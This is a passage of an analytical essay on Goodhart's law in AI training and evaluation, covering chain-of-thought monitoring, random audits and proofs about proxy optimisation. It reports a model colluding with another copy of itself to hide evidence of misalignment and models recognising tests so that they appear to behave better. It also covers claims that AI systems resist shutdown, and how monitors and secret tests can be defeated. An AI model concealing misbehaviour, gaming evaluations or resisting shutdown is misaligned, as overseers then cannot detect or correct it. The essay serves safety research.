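The monitor's record is the same in the last two rows, so the developer cannot tell from it whether she has stopped the cheating or hidden it. To find out, she needs a second measure that was not used in training. If another monitor catches half of all cheating, whatever its form, it will report about 5 cases in the last row and none in the row above.

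The chain of thought can be such a measure if developers don't penalise what it reveals. METR credits OpenAI with not training against it, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. METR also took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, since more serious tendencies would probably have shown up too. It says it might worry more if future models show far fewer faults, because they may have learned to evade detection. In one incident that OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR's reassurance depends partly on OpenAI having shared such incidents. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, and METR warns the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

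A measure can lose some of its value even if it is never used in training. Suppose nine training runs in ten produce a system that cheats, and the second monitor misses one in five of those systems. If a developer keeps starting again until a system passes, 64% of the systems released this way will cheat. After a failed check, it is better to change the training method than to repeat it until a system passes.

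### Tests that depend on secrecy

Lucas advised governments to be open about their rules, but AI testers often rely on secrecy because they want to know how a system behaves when it has no sign that it is being tested. METR reports that Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and that its reasoning referred to the evaluation environment.

The effect on a test can be large. Take a system that misbehaves in 20% of ordinary cases but only 2% of the cases it recognises as tests. The rate that testers measure is then

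20% − 18% × (share of tests recognised).

If the system recognises half the tests, they will measure a misbehaviour rate of 11%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate will be 3.8%, even though that version behaves just as badly in ordinary use. The share of tests recognised has the same role here as expected inflation had in the old Phillips curve.

The conflict with Lucas's advice is smaller than it looks, because he wanted governments to announce rules, not each individual action. A tax office can announce that it audits 5% of returns at random without saying which ones. Someone who gains £1,000 by cheating if he isn't audited, but loses £25,000 if he is, loses £300 on average. If he could tell which returns the office would audit, he would be honest on those and cheat on the other 95%. A developer can likewise be open about how often she tests a system and what she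 expects of it, as long as the system cannot tell the tests from ordinary work.

That condition is harder to meet for AI than for tax returns. The tax office picks from real returns, while AI testers usually have to invent their cases, and a capable system may detect that they are artificial. Testers can avoid this by checking a random sample of real work. OpenAI found some of Sol's incidents by monitoring its own internal use. But misbehaviour in real work can do harm before anyone checks it. The threat of an audit also deters only those who mind the penalty, and a developer can't assume that a system will respond to penalties as a taxpayer does. If it doesn't, random checks will still measure its behaviour but will not improve it.

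### General arguments that proxies must fail

Some researchers argue that any proxy will fail if a system pursues it hard enough, whether or not people's preferences change. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a mathematical model of this failure, published by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in 2020. In the model, the world has several good features, and the proxy counts only some of them. Each feature uses up limited resources and has a minimum level. Maximising the proxy drives every uncounted feature to its minimum, because the system can raise the proxy by moving any resources still spent on those features to the counted ones.

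In Neth's example, the features are happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can go below zero. Their true value is x + y, and resources limit them to combinations where

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best outcome has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. A proxy that counts only happiness leads to 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That lowers the total from 6 if the world starts with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 if the world starts with 2 of each, so even a very incomplete proxy can do some good.

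Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell needed a technical condition called compactness to show that the harm can be arbitrarily large. Neth objects that this condition is too weak, because it guarantees harm only if the neglected feature can fall far enough, and too strong, because it excludes any measure of value that has a limit on how bad things can get. He proposes two other conditions. Under "Minimal Balance", the best possible world has more than the minimum of at least one feature that the proxy leaves out. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to the best world, though it may still improve on the present one. Under "Actual Balance", every world with the minimum of some neglected feature would be worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then leaves things worse than doing nothing. The example meets Actual Balance if it starts with 3 of each feature but not if it starts with 2.

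Actual Balance is plausible for many proxies. A university department that rewards only the number of papers may well end up worse off if the papers' significance falls to nothing. But whether the condition holds depends on the particular world and proxy, so it must be checked case by case. The model also assumes that the features compete for resources. Politeness and accuracy in a chatbot's answers need not compete, in which case a proxy that counts only politeness might not reduce accuracy.

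The proof describes only where the system ends up. Suppose it starts with 3 of each feature and first uses the spare resources. Happiness rises to 3.58 while beauty stays at 3, so the total goes from 6 to 6.58. After that, happiness can rise only if beauty falls. When beauty has fallen to 2, happiness is 4 and the total is back to 6. A designer who stops the system before then has gained from the proxy. She could also forbid the system to let beauty fall below 3, in which case the worst result of maximising happiness is a total of 6.58. She would only need to notice when beauty crosses that threshold, which may be easier than measuring it exactly.

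One remedy Neth discusses is to stop when things get worse, which he finds plausible for public policy. It requires the designer to know whether true value is going up or down, but not by how much. Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy so that it always covers the features that matter most and least at that moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that this can lead to the best outcome, but the designer would have to measure the same things she used a proxy for because they were hard to measure.

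Neth's argument doesn't depend on anyone changing their behaviour. In the example, the relation between happiness, beauty and value stays the same throughout. The argument therefore shows that an invariant base is not enough if the proxy leaves out something important, but it doesn't show that AI objectives lack such a base.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a trained system never fully meets its objective, because its design cannot represent every possible solution, its training data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best solution available. They add that nobody can write down exactly what the developer wants. They conclude that strong optimisation will by default make the system work against its developers' intentions, that nobody can identify in advance the point at which this begins, and that there should be a limit on how far companies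 optimise general-purpose AI. They leave out the effects of a system on its own data because they consider research on this too preliminary, but they expect such effects to make matters worse.

The first step is safe but establishes very little, because an error can be greater than zero and still be too small to matter. The argument therefore depends on what strong optimisation does to small errors. Maier and colleagues cite mathematical results under which the outcome can get worse without limit, and say that the conditions for a milder result are narrow and unlikely to hold. This last claim is a judgement about real systems that the proofs cannot establish, and they say only that severe failure is "plausibly" the default.

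Their claim about the turning point is too strong as a general rule. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n sampling held far beyond the range they had fitted it to, so researchers can sometimes predict a decline. But Gao and colleagues had a fixed "gold" model that supplied the true scores. A company that wants to satisfy its users has no measure that reliable, and its users may change while it trains its model.

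The disagreement about limits therefore depends largely on whether a designer can stop after the decline has begun. Maier and colleagues expect capable systems to resist correction, since a system cannot keep pursuing its objective once people switch it off. Neth says some evidence suggests that current language models resist being shut down, but that it is unclear how much of this is role-play. In his example, a designer who notices the trouble only when beauty has fallen to 2 is no worse off than when she began. If she cannot switch the system off then, it goes on to 4.25.
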